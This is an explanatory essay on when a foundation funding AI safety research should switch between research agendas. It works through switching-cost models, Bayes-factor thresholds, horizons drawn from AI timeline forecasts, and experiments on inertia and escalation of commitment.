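Jun (2005), in *Costly switching and investment volatility*, keeps the usual bandit assumption that idle options do not change, and models the profit from the investment in use as a random walk. The main result is that an investor needs a larger gain before switching when profits are more volatile.

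The formula above still applies to two equally volatile agendas under Jun's assumption. One of the two is always in use, so the lead is always changing, and σ is now the volatility of the agenda in use. If both agendas changed constantly and independently, the lead would be 1.4 times as volatile and the band about a quarter wider.

The answer is very different if the incumbent is reliable and the alternative changes only when the foundation funds it. The foundation learns nothing while it stays, so waiting has no value and it should move either now or never. Once it has moved, it can keep the alternative if things go well and return if they go badly. The same method gives a return threshold of rK + 1/λ. In the example, the foundation should try the alternative even when it looks up to 0.32 a year worse than the incumbent, and go back only if it falls 0.72 behind. Because it can return, the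 foundation in the original example would leave a reliable 0.5 a year for an untested agenda with an expected output of about 0.24.

So with identical values of r, σ and K, the foundation should wait for a lead of 0.43 if it can learn about the alternative without funding it, and switch at a deficit of 0.32 if it can't. Most real cases lie in between. A foundation considering an agenda that three other funders already support can learn a good deal by reading. If the agenda has no other backers, nobody will produce the missing evidence while the foundation waits.

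### Learning about something that doesn't change

A random walk is a good model for agendas whose real prospects keep changing, for instance because each generation of AI models makes some methods obsolete and others feasible. But often the foundation is learning about a fixed fact, such as whether a method works at all. Its estimate then moves less each year as results accumulate, so σ falls and the band narrows.

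Suppose the foundation's initial uncertainty about the lead has a standard deviation of 0.6, and each year's results measure the lead with an error of 1.2. The volatility of its estimate starts at 0.3, falls to 0.15 after four years and reaches 0.075 after twelve. The formula then gives thresholds of 0.43, 0.28 and 0.18. These are somewhat too high because the formula assumes volatility will stay at its current level, when it will keep falling. Eventually there is almost nothing left to learn, and the threshold approaches 0.05, the level for a foundation that ignores future changes.

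A band can narrow in this way even when the decision isn't a choice between two options. *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (Cohen, Henckel and colleagues, 2018) studies someone who acts on a working estimate of an unknown quantity. Changing the working estimate has a fixed cost, and keeping it has a cost that grows with its distance from the best current Bayesian estimate. When the fixed cost is small, the best policy is to keep the working estimate until that distance passes a threshold proportional to the standard deviation of the Bayesian estimate. If the unknown quantity is constant, the variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, so quadrupling the evidence roughly halves the band.

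As Cohen and colleagues point out, this is the same as running a two-sided hypothesis test. The person changes the estimate when the difference exceeds a fixed number of standard errors, and that number serves as the significance level. The number grows with the fourth root of the cost of a change, because the penalty rises with the square of the error. The two-agenda problem has a cube root instead because its loss rises in direct proportion to the lead. Cutting the cost to an eighth would narrow this band by 40 percent, compared with half in the two-agenda problem.

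Cohen and colleagues find that when the data are poor, the best policy uses a test with a lower confidence level. Poor data shift the estimate slowly, so waiting for more brings little benefit. A foundation that knows no good experiment is coming soon therefore has less reason to wait for strong evidence than one that expects a decisive result next year.

The foundation can still update its estimate of the lead after every paper, even if it changes its funding once a decade. It needs a current estimate to notice when the lead has reached the threshold. *Prescribed Bayesian Efficiency under Lifetime Adjustment Costs* (2026) cites work by Baley and Turen that similarly separates updating a belief from revising a forecast when each revision has a fixed cost.

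### Other kinds of change

Greater volatility doesn't always widen the band. Baldwin's *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) examines firms' entry and exit decisions under a broad class of processes, instead of assuming a random walk. Higher sunk costs tend to widen the band, but the effect of volatility depends on the process. When shocks last longer, well-entrenched firms become more likely to leave, and the band narrows for marginal firms. The usual advice to delay also reverses for some research projects, as a later section explains.

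The lead the foundation needs before switching depends on how long that lead will last. A permanent lead of 0.05 is enough to offset the switching cost. If the lead fades at a rate of 40 percent a year, it is worth only twice its yearly value instead of ten times, and the foundation needs a lead of 0.25 to offset the same cost. The threshold should therefore be higher for an agenda that is ahead because of one fashionable result than for one that is ahead because it has solved a lasting problem. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* describes the extreme case, in which each period's prediction has no connection to the next and the trader should act only when a single period's expected gain exceeds the trading cost.

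An unknown trend widens the band instead. *Increasing Risk* (2014) replaces the random walk in Dixit's model with a process whose trend turns out, at random, to be either upward or downward. This moves the entry and exit triggers further apart than ordinary noise does. A new agenda may be in this position if it will either take off or die out and nobody can yet tell which. The foundation then has more reason to wait than the random-walk formula suggests, provided that the evidence will appear without its money.

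A large funder may also change an agenda's prospects by supporting it, for example by training people who go on to attract others. Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, analyze a model with this feature. They use the example of an advertiser that can run a campaign at low or high intensity. High intensity costs more and gradually pulls customers' goodwill toward a higher level. Each switch has a fixed cost, which may be different for raising intensity than for lowering it.

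The advertiser should either follow a pair of thresholds or settle permanently on one intensity after at most one immediate change. The choice between these policies depends on the difference in profit between running at high intensity forever and at low intensity forever. In this model that difference has an upper and a lower limit, so a change can cost more than the advertiser could ever gain from it. Likewise, if the yearly outputs of the foundation's two agendas could never differ by more than 0.05, then with K = 0.5 and r = 0.1 it should never switch between them, however certain it became about which was better.

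A band of inaction can exist even without uncertainty. In *Optimal hysteresis for a class of deterministic deteriorating two-armed bandit problem*, Hongler and Dusonchet (2004) consider two options whose rewards decline predictably with use, and describe the best policy with switching curves. A research agenda closely resembles such an option when its easiest problems get solved first.

Suppose two agendas each start at 1 unit a year and lose 0.05 for every year of work, while the idle one keeps its value. If switching were free, the foundation would keep alternating to work on whichever agenda yielded more. With a switching cost, the equation for h still holds if λ is replaced by the ratio of r to the yearly decline, which is 2 here. At K = 0.5, the threshold is 0.36. The foundation should work on one agenda for about seven years, until it yields 0.36 less than the other, then switch, and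 switch again about every fourteen years after that.

In a follow-up, Hongler and Dusonchet propose an approximate rule for more general bandits with setup costs or delays. Like the rule of Asawa and Teneketzis, it gives each project two indices, and the difference between them creates the band. They consider the band essential when setup is costly, because the rule would otherwise keep switching between projects.

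## How strong the evidence must be

After a discouraging result, a funder needs to know whether the evidence against the current agenda is strong enough to justify leaving it. The funder can express this threshold as a Bayes factor, and a small example shows how to calculate it.

### An agenda with five years left

Suppose the foundation's incumbent agenda rests on one premise, for example that a language model's internal activity reveals whether the model is lying. The agenda yields 1 unit a year if the premise is true and nothing if it is false. The foundation initially gives the premise a probability of p = 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The alternative agenda yields a certain 0.5 a year. The switching cost is K = 0.5, both agendas have five useful years left, and there is no discounting. The team produces papers and tools whether or not the premise is true, so only a separate test can settle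 whether it is.

With no switching cost and no test coming, staying is worth 5p and leaving is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the foundation should leave if p is below 1/2. A probability of 1/2 is odds of 1 to 1, so the evidence has to divide the original odds by 4.

The switching cost reduces the value of leaving to 2. The foundation should now leave if 5p is below 2, which means p is below 2/5, or odds of 2 to 3. It needs a Bayes factor of 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6.

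Suppose instead that switching is free, but one more year of work on the incumbent will end in a decisive test. If the premise is true, the foundation stays for all five years and gets 5. If it is false, the foundation gets nothing in the first year and then 2 from four years on the alternative. Staying is therefore worth 5p + 2(1−p), or 2 + 3p, which is less than the 2.5 from switching now only if p is below 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. The factor is then 20.

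With both the test and the cost, a foundation that stays and gets a bad result can expect 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Staying is worth 1.5 + 3.5p and leaving now is worth 2, so the threshold for p is 1/7, or odds of 1 to 6. The factor is 24.

| Situation | Staying is worth | Leaving now is worth | Leave if p is below | Bayes factor needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cost, no test | 5p | 2.5 | 1/2 | 4 |
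| Switching cost only | 5p | 2 | 2/5 | 6 |
| Test after a year only | 2 + 3p | 2.5 | 1/6 | 20 |
| Both | 1.5 + 3.5p | 2 | 1/7 | 24 |

The bad result described at the start had a Bayes factor of 3, which isn't enough in any of these situations. Two independent results of that strength give a factor of 9, which is enough to justify leaving the agenda if no test is coming, but not if one is.

The Bayes factors depend on the foundation's initial belief, although the thresholds for p do not. In the last row, a foundation that started at 90 percent would need a factor of 54, and one that started at 60 percent would need only 9.

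### What the coming test is worth

The test raises the standard of evidence for switching much more than the switching cost does. The switching cost is a one-time loss of half a year's output. Waiting for the test loses at most half a unit of output, and it can keep the foundation from abandoning an agenda that would have produced twice as much as the alternative for years.

The factor needed in the last row depends on how soon the test comes. It falls from 24 to 12 if the test takes two years of work instead of one, and to 8 if it takes three. At four years it is 6, the same as with no test, because a foundation with one year left would gain nothing by paying to switch.

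The strength of evidence needed also depends on how good the test is. Suppose the test has an 80 percent chance of a positive result if the premise is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. Staying for the year and acting on the result is then worth 1.425 + 3.075p, and the factor falls from 24 to about 17. If the chance of a positive result when the premise is true is only 30 percent, the factor falls to about 9. A research leader who asks for one more year should say what the year's experiment would show and how often it would miss a true effect.

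The calculation so far assumes that the test happens only if the foundation funds the whole agenda for another year. If someone else will run the test anyway, the foundation can leave now and come back if the premise turns out to be true. Leaving costs 0.5 and brings in 0.5 during the first year. After that, it is worth 3.5 if the premise is true (four years of output minus the cost of returning) and 2 if it is false, so the total value of leaving is 2 + 1.5p. Leaving is better than staying if p is below 1/4, which requires evidence with a factor of 12. The separate test therefore removes two thirds of the increase from 6 to 24, and the rest remains because returning has a cost. If switching cost nothing, a separate test would bring the factor back to 4.

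Paying for a small version of the test works nearly as well. At a price of 0.1 units, the factor is 16. A later section covers how to fund such tests.

### Two funders with the same beliefs

A second foundation already backs the alternative and is deciding whether to enter the uncertain agenda. If it stays, it gets 2.5. Entering costs 0.5. The foundation then gets 5 if the premise is true, and otherwise returns to the alternative after a year and gets 1.5. If p is the probability that the premise is true, the expected value of entering is 1 + 3.5p, so the foundation should enter only if p is above 3/7.

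The first foundation should stay if p is above 1/7. At p = 0.3, staying is worth 2.55 to the first foundation and leaving is worth 2. For the second foundation, entering is worth 2.05 and staying is worth 2.5, so both should keep their agendas. Neither can infer from the other's choice that they disagree about the science. A third foundation that is just starting, and would pay the same to set up either agenda, should choose the uncertain one if p is above 2/7, which is halfway between the other two thresholds.

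Without the test, the band of inaction would run from 2/5 to 3/5. The test moves the whole band down because it makes the uncertain agenda more attractive to everyone. But if the second foundation can read the result of a test the first one is paying for, it should wait a year unless p is above 3/4.

### How many years are left

The foundation has to recover the switching cost in the years that remain. With T years left and no test, staying is worth Tp and leaving is worth T/2 − 0.5, so the foundation should leave if p is below (T−1)/(2T). Starting from odds of 4 to 1, the Bayes factor needed to justify leaving is 4(T+1)/(T−1). If there is a decisive test after one year and at least two years are left, the threshold is 1/(T+2) and the factor is 4(T+1).

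| Years left | Leave if p is below, no test | Bayes factor | Leave if p is below, test after a year | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9/20 | 4.9 | 1/12 | 44 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 6 | 1/7 | 24 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 8 | 1/5 | 16 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 12 | 1/4 | 12 |
| 1 | Never | None suffices | Never | None suffices |

In the last year, even proof that the premise is false wouldn't justify a switch, since the alternative would produce 0.5 and the switching cost is 0.5.

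When no test is coming, a longer horizon reduces the evidence needed to justify switching agendas, because the foundation has more years to recover the switching cost. If a test is coming, a longer horizon instead increases the evidence needed, because the extra years make it more valuable to know which agenda is better, while the loss from waiting a year for the result stays the same.

### Choosing a horizon when forecasts disagree

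In AI safety, the horizon depends largely on how soon AI itself will make an agenda's work obsolete or too late. Forecasts of this differ by decades. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a late November discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an extreme form of superintelligence within about three years at more than 50 percent. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put it at 10 to 20 percent, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

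Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when computing power is fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long-running feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as needing so much data, would then disappear quickly. Earlier in November, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, had told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel forecasts superintelligence by 2030.

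A foundation must first decide which event would make its agenda obsolete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That might end an agenda on software tools, but probably not one on treaties. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses a later event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He calls this the deadline for alignment in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

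Ord recommends using the whole forecast instead of a single year. When no test is coming, the values of staying and leaving both rise linearly with the number of years left, so the foundation needs only the expected number of useful years, which can be very different from the median. Halstead's median for the Automated Coder is January 2029, about two years away, and a two-year horizon would require a Bayes factor of 12. But Halstead gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives after 2049. Few agendas stay productive for more than ten years, so years beyond the tenth are not counted. The expected number is then about four, and the required Bayes factor is 6.7.

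The table applies the same method to five forecasts, starting from December 2026. The expected years are rough because they come from smooth curves through the few percentiles each source gives.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Expected useful years, out of ten | Bayes factor needed, no test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 4 | 6.7 |
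| Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 5 | 6 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 8 | 5.1 |
| Expert panel | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 | 9 | 5 |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. Its median of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, which the typical expert gave an 80 percent chance.

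For four of the five forecasts, the foundation needs a factor between 5 and 7, even though the medians of those four are more than twenty years apart. Only Kokotajlo's forecast changes the answer much, and there the factor is very sensitive to the expected number of years. It would be 12 with two expected years instead of one and a half, and with one year or less no evidence would be enough. Kokotajlo's forecast also weakens the case for waiting for a test, because it implies about an even chance that the Automated Coder arrives before a year-long test produces results.

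A foundation that takes several forecasts seriously should average the expected years and then calculate the Bayes factor. Weighting Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts equally gives 4.75 years and a factor of about 6. Averaging their two factors instead would give 12.6, which is too high because the few scenarios with almost no time left would largely determine the decision.

Track records can help set the weights. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems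 was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The expert panel has also tended to underestimate progress. Its median forecast for the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

This is a good reason to shorten the panel's horizon, but cutting it from nine years to seven raises the factor only from 5 to 5.3, which hardly affects the decision. Todd's record also covers mostly benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, and those effects may be closer to what ends an agenda's usefulness.

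The forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August the median was November 2027. A funder who relies on the shorter forecasts should recalculate the horizon at every review. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a funder who expects regulation or a pause should allow more time.

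An agenda that pays off only at the end needs a different calculation. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, with a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, which leaves the project with 80 percent of its value. Suppose the alternative produced nothing for five years and then 2.5 units at once. On Ord's forecast it would be worth 2 units, or 1.5 after the switching cost, and the Bayes factor needed to leave the incumbent would be about 8. If the same output arrived year by year, the factor would be about 6. Ord adds that even a loss of 20 to 50 percent matters little if the slower project would otherwise have ten times the impact.

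### Converting a research result into a Bayes factor

To use any of these thresholds, the foundation has to estimate how likely a given result is if the premise is true and how likely it is if the premise is false. The best time to write down both estimates is before the result arrives, when nobody can adjust them to fit it. The agenda's supporters are well placed to make the first estimate, and its critics the second.

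In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) call a factor between 1 and 3 "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 3 and 20 positive evidence, one between 20 and 150 strong, and anything higher very strong. On this scale, the foundation can leave on positive evidence if no test is coming but needs strong evidence if one is. The labels don't depend on the stakes, though. Kass and Raftery mention an argument that forensic evidence would need to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 to settle a criminal trial on its own, ten times the level the statistician Harold Jeffreys called decisive.

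Most discouraging results are failures to find an effect, and the usual significance test can't measure how strong they are as evidence. Kass and Raftery describe biologists whose theory predicted that two groups of bacteria would have equal mutation rates. The rates were about equal and the test found no significant difference, but the biologists couldn't tell how much this supported their theory. In another example, the basketball player Larry Bird's shooting over 44 games looked no streakier than coin flips, either because there were no streaks or because 44 games were too few to show them.

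How strongly a negative result counts against a premise depends on how likely the experiment was to find the effect if it existed. Suppose an experiment has an 80 percent chance of a positive result if the premise is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. A negative result then has a probability of 0.20 if the premise is true and 0.95 if it is false, which gives a Bayes factor of 4.75 against the premise. If the experiment had only a 30 percent chance of finding a real effect, the factor would be 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. For a single negative result to reach a Bayes factor of 24, the experiment would need more than a 96 percent chance of finding a real effect.

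A premise often has several versions. Suppose the foundation thinks that, if internal activity reveals lying at all, it is equally likely to do so in all models or only in some. A method then fails on the newest model. The chance of this failure was 5 percent under the first version and 35 percent under the second, for an average of 20 percent. If the chance was 60 percent under a false premise, the factor is 3. The agenda's supporters may reply that they only ever meant the second version, which would reduce the factor to 1.7. Kass and Raftery's method doesn't allow this, because it averages over the versions using the weights they had before the result. The result also makes the narrower version much more likely than the broader one. If the agenda would produce less under the narrower version, the foundation should lower its forecast of the output as well as p.

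The foundation should also ask how the result came to be reported. If a group tried ten setups and reported only the one that failed, the relevant probability is that of at least one failure in ten tries. If each setup has a 20 percent chance of failing even when the premise is true, that probability is 89 percent, and the factor is only about 1.1.

### Results that share a weakness

Two independent negative results, each with a factor of 4.75, give a combined factor of 22.6. That would be enough to justify leaving if switching were free and a test were coming, but it falls just short once the switching cost is included. Two experiments that share a model, data and code can also fail for the same reason, so multiplying their factors can overstate the evidence.

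Kass and Raftery's formula accounts for this by using the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones. For the second experiment, the foundation should estimate the probability of a negative result if the premise is true *and the first experiment had already failed*. Suppose that each experiment has a 20 percent chance of failing under a true premise, and that 15 of those percentage points come from a possible flaw in the shared setup, which would make both fail. The chance of two failures is then about 15.3 percent, compared with 4 percent if the experiments were independent. Under a false premise, it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. The combined factor is 5.9, which is slightly too low to justify abandoning the agenda even if no test is coming.

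So the second experiment adds a factor of only about 1.2, and more negative results from the same setup would add nothing. An experiment by another team, using a different model and method, could add the full factor of 4.75. If most of the discouraging papers use one benchmark, their number is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

### When the alternative is uncertain too

Reliable alternatives are hard to find in AI safety. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Suppose the alternative has a 50 percent chance of yielding 1 a year and otherwise yields nothing. If the foundation would never find out which case it was in, the calculation doesn't change, because the expected output is still 0.5 a year.

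Leaving becomes more attractive if a year of work on the alternative would settle whether it succeeds. Suppose first that no test of the incumbent is coming. A foundation that leaves loses 0.5 by switching and expects 2.5 from the alternative. If the alternative fails, the foundation can lose another 0.5 and return for four years, which is worth 4p − 0.5. Leaving is therefore worth 1.75 + 2p in total, and staying is worth 5p. The foundation should leave if p is below 0.58, which requires evidence against the incumbent by a factor of only 2.9 instead of 6. At p = 0.55 it should try the alternative even though the incumbent has the higher expected output.

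If a year's work would settle either agenda, staying is worth 1.5 + 3.5p, as before, and leaving is still worth 1.75 + 2p. The threshold is 1/6 and the factor is 20, compared with 24 for a reliable alternative. The factor now depends heavily on the cost of returning. It would fall to 8 if the foundation could return for free, whereas with a reliable alternative it would stay at 24 even then. Banks and Sundaram's proof relies on the same difference.

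The evidence must be much stronger when the alternative is less promising. If the alternative has a 20 percent chance of success instead of 50, the foundation should leave immediately only if p is below 2/47, or about 4 percent, which requires a Bayes factor of 90. Evidence against the incumbent doesn't improve the alternatives, so a foundation in this position may find it more useful to look for better ones than to test the incumbent's premise again.

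## When to leave sooner than the model advises

A switching cost normally gives a funder a reason to stay with an agenda that has fallen somewhat behind. But a firm should sometimes abandon a research project that is still profitable, as Weeds showed in *Reverse Hysteresis* (1999). A funder who follows a threshold can also stay too long because one of the threshold's assumptions is false, or because people attached to the current agenda supplied the numbers.

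### When a discovery is worth postponing

In Weeds's model, a firm pays a set-up cost to open a research project and a running cost for as long as the project continues. The chance of a discovery is the same each year, however long the firm has been trying. When the discovery comes, the firm patents it and immediately sells the patent at the market price, which follows a random walk. The firm has no competitors. It can close the project and reopen it later by paying the set-up cost again.

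The set-up cost makes the firm reluctant to close the project, as in Dixit's model of entry and exit. But the firm can sell the discovery only once, so if it makes the discovery when the price is low, it loses the chance to make it when the price is higher. Closing the project preserves that chance, which gives the firm a reason to close earlier. Weeds calls this the discovery effect.

For example, suppose a firm can pay 1 to make a discovery that it can sell today for 1.1. Next year the price will be either 1.65 or 0.55, with equal probability. Going ahead today earns 0.1. Waiting, and going ahead only at the higher price, earns an expected 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 next year, worth 0.29 today at β = 0.9. The firm should therefore wait, even though the project is already profitable and next year's expected price is the same as today's.

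In Weeds's main numerical example, the price typically changes by 20 percent a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, a discovery takes two years on average, and set-up costs as much as six months of running the project. The project breaks even at a price of 1.

| Model | Price at which to start | Price at which to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring future changes | 1.025 | 1.00 |
| Dixit's entry and exit model | 1.31 | 0.80 |
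| Weeds's research model | 2.36 | 1.06 |

A producer in Dixit's model should keep operating at a loss until the price falls to 0.80. The research firm should close at 1.06, when its expected revenue is still 6 percent above its running costs.

This reversal happens only if the set-up cost is small and a discovery is expected soon. With the other numbers unchanged, it occurs in Weeds's equations only when the set-up cost is below about ten months of running costs. If a discovery took ten years on average, the limit would be about five months. As the chance of discovery approaches zero, the model becomes the same as Dixit's.

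The foundation in the earlier examples would not meet the first condition, because it would lose 0.5 units of output by returning to its incumbent, as much as a full year's budget produces.

The discovery effect is also weaker for a safety funder, who doesn't sell results. If a team finds a way to detect deception in 2027, the method will still be available in 2029, when it may be more valuable, and other researchers can build on it in the meantime. The funder gains nothing by finding it later and may lose a lot if powerful AI arrives first. Most of the benefits of safety research go to outsiders, and Weeds notes that a social planner would wait as the firm does only if the research has no benefits for outsiders.

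Some safety work does resemble the firm's patent. A policy group may get only one serious hearing for a proposal, and would waste it by finishing the proposal while legislators are busy with something else. A funder can recognize such a case by asking whether it would rather have the result next year than today. If so, and if the work would be easy to restart, it may be right to pause it even when it is going well.

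### Alternatives that change without the funder's money

The standard bandit model assumes that an agenda does not change while it is idle. *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2019) instead lets the average reward of every option change at any time, and limits only the total change, V, over T rounds. It measures regret against a player who always uses whichever option is best at that moment, a harder standard than the best single option. With n options, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows like (nV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), even though switching is free. If V grows in proportion to T, no rule can make the average regret per round shrink toward zero.

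Besbes and colleagues point out that the player also has to forget old information at a suitable rate. For a foundation, this means becoming less certain about an agenda it hasn't examined for a while. Suppose that four years ago it judged the alternative to be 0.2 units a year behind the incumbent, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the lead has a volatility of 0.3, the standard deviation is now √(0.15² + 4 × 0.3²), or 0.62. The chance that the alternative is ahead by at least 0.43, the earlier threshold for switching, was practically zero four years ago and is now about 15 percent.

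The alternative could just as easily have fallen further behind, so the foundation should reassess it before deciding to switch. If the latest assessment of the alternative discusses AI models that nobody uses any more, the foundation is comparing this year's incumbent with an alternative that may have changed since.

### Alternatives that won't wait

A foundation with five useful years left and a decisive test a year away needed a Bayes factor of 24 against the incumbent's premise to justify leaving at once. That calculation also assumed that the alternative would still be available after a year.

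Suppose there is an even chance that the alternative's team will break up during that year. If the test goes badly, the foundation can expect only 0.75 from switching, instead of 1.5. If p is the probability that the premise is true, staying is worth 0.75 + 4.25p and leaving now is worth 2, so the foundation should leave if p is below 5/17. The required factor falls from 24 to 9.6. If the team is certain to break up, the factor is 6, the same as with no test, because the foundation could not switch after a bad result.

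A long preparation time can have the same effect. If the alternative produces nothing until the end of its fifth year, and then 2.5 units at once, a foundation that waits a year has missed its chance. The foundation can find the latest useful starting date by counting back from the deadline, and it has no reason to wait for a test whose results will arrive after that date.

### Tests that don't settle the question

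A bandit player sees the reward from each play, but a safety funder may not, because many agendas are meant for AI systems more capable than any that exist. The foundation can find out whether a method works on present models, but it may not learn whether the method works on the systems it is meant for until they are in use.

This reduces the value of waiting for a test. Suppose next year's test on present models has an 80 percent chance of giving the right answer about later models, whether the premise is true or false. Staying and acting on the result is then worth 1.2 + 3.3p, and the factor needed to justify leaving now falls from 24 to 12.5.

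A test that is always a year away does more damage. Suppose the foundation gives the premise a 30 percent chance of being true, and each year the team promises a decisive result by the next. If the foundation believes the promise, then with five years left it should leave only if that chance is below 1/7. The threshold rises to 1/6, 1/5 and 1/4 in the following years, still below 30 percent, and in the last year switching is no longer worthwhile. The foundation therefore never leaves, although each decision to stay would have been correct if the result had arrived as promised. It can expect 1.5 units from five years on the incumbent, compared with 2 from leaving at the start.

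The missed deadline is evidence that the next one may be missed too. If the foundation would leave after a second delay, it should stay after the first only if it thinks the test has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving in the coming year.

### How people behave when switching is costly

Musshoff, Odening and colleagues (2013), in *Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, compared the choices of 63 German farmers with a calculated best policy. Each farmer played 20 rounds online. A round began with a project that paid 1,000 points. The payment then rose or fell each period, by 200 points for some farmers and 500 for others. The farmer could close the project at any time and receive 11,000 points, but could not reopen it and had to close it by the tenth period.

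The interest rate was 10 percent, so 11,000 points would earn 1,100 a period. That is more than the project paid at first, and farmers who ignored the value of waiting would have closed almost immediately, in period 0.4 on average. The best policy, adjusted for each farmer's attitude to risk, was to close in period 4.4 on average. The farmers actually closed in period 6.2. They closed too late in 52 percent of the rounds, too early in 22 percent and at the right time in 26 percent.

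The farmers understood that waiting had value, but they waited too long. An earlier experiment by Sandri, Schade and colleagues, *Holding on for too long?*, also found that entrepreneurs and others held on longer than the theory recommends. Attachment could explain this, but so could a simple rule. Musshoff and colleagues simulated farmers who closed after two losses in a row, and their errors were similar in average and spread to those of the real farmers.

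Unlike the farmers, who knew the odds, a funder has to learn them. In Ashby and Teodorescu's *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* (2019), 131 people chose repeatedly between two options whose average payoffs they could learn only by trying them. Each person made 50 choices for each of three pairs of options. The averages were equal in one pair and differed by 6 or 12 points in the others. Each switch cost 0, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

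The table covers ten choices near the end of the two unequal pairs, when switching to the better option would still have earned back the switching cost.

| Cost of a switch | Always chose the better option | Of those who never switched, share on the better option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 58 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 points | 74 percent | 81 percent |
| 20 points | 77 percent | 78 percent |

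A switching cost therefore helped some people settle on the better option and left others stuck on the worse one. In about a fifth of cases with a cost, people chose the worse option all ten times. A second study of 253 people swapped the two options halfway through and found much the same pattern.

Ashby and Teodorescu measured how often people chose the higher-paying option but didn't calculate an optimal policy. They also note that sticking with a slightly worse option saves time. Still, the people who got stuck probably explored too little. When the options differed by 6 points and the switching cost was 20, trying the other option on the second choice would have lost them 46 points if it was worse and they switched back, and gained them 274 if it was better and they stayed.

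People can also switch too much. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) gave 157 people a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where a click paid 3 cents on average. Players had 100 clicks, and switching rooms used one. In one version, a door disappeared for good if the player ignored it for 15 clicks. Players switched an average of 16.7 times in that version and 7.5 times when the doors were permanent. Players with disappearing doors earned 14 percent less than they would have by staying in one room, compared with 8 percent less for those with permanent doors.

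Some of this switching was reasonable, since the players didn't know that the rooms paid equally well. But disappearing doors still led to more switching when Shin and Ariely told players that the averages were the same. In a later experiment, players could bring back a lost door for free, yet they still switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 when the doors were permanent. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike seeing an option disappear, apart from any use they might have for it.

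A foundation may react the same way when it hears that a promising group will close without a grant. It should give that threat only as much weight as the calculation supports. If there is a one-half chance of losing the alternative, as in the example above, the original discouraging result would still not justify leaving.

### Attachment to a failing project

Escalation of commitment means continuing with a failing project because one is committed to it. Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017), in *Equity stakes and exit*, tested whether having a stake in a project is enough to cause this. Participants saw noisy reports from a firm and judged whether its underlying profits were high or low. "Entrepreneurs" received the firm's profits and decided when to close it. "Advisors" saw the same reports and recommended when to close it, but earned money only for accurate estimates.

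The advisors' recommendations for low-profit firms were nearly optimal on average, while the entrepreneurs closed too late. Both groups responded more to good news than to bad. They responded about equally to good news, but the entrepreneurs responded less to bad news than the advisors did. Nobody had sunk any money into the firm, and hard work couldn't improve it, so neither sunk costs nor effort can explain the delay.

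The entrepreneurs' decisions were close to optimal given what they believed, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a formula. A foundation usually gets its estimates of the switching cost, and of what a bad result means, from the team it already funds, which knows the work best and has the most to lose. With five years left and no test coming, the foundation needed a factor of 6 to leave. Two independent bad results with a factor of 3 each give a total of 9, so it would leave. If the team treats each result as a factor of only 2, the total is 4 and the foundation stays. It also stays if the team reports the evidence correctly but puts the switching cost at 1 instead of 0.5, because the required factor is then 9.3.

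Drug companies face this problem with far more money at stake. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Young firms that had not yet developed a successful drug were more likely than established firms to move a candidate from Phase I, the first trials in people, to Phase II. Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that managers of single-product firms pressed on at their shareholders' expense because they were reluctant to give up their only viable drug. Managers with several drugs in development were more willing to drop a weak one.

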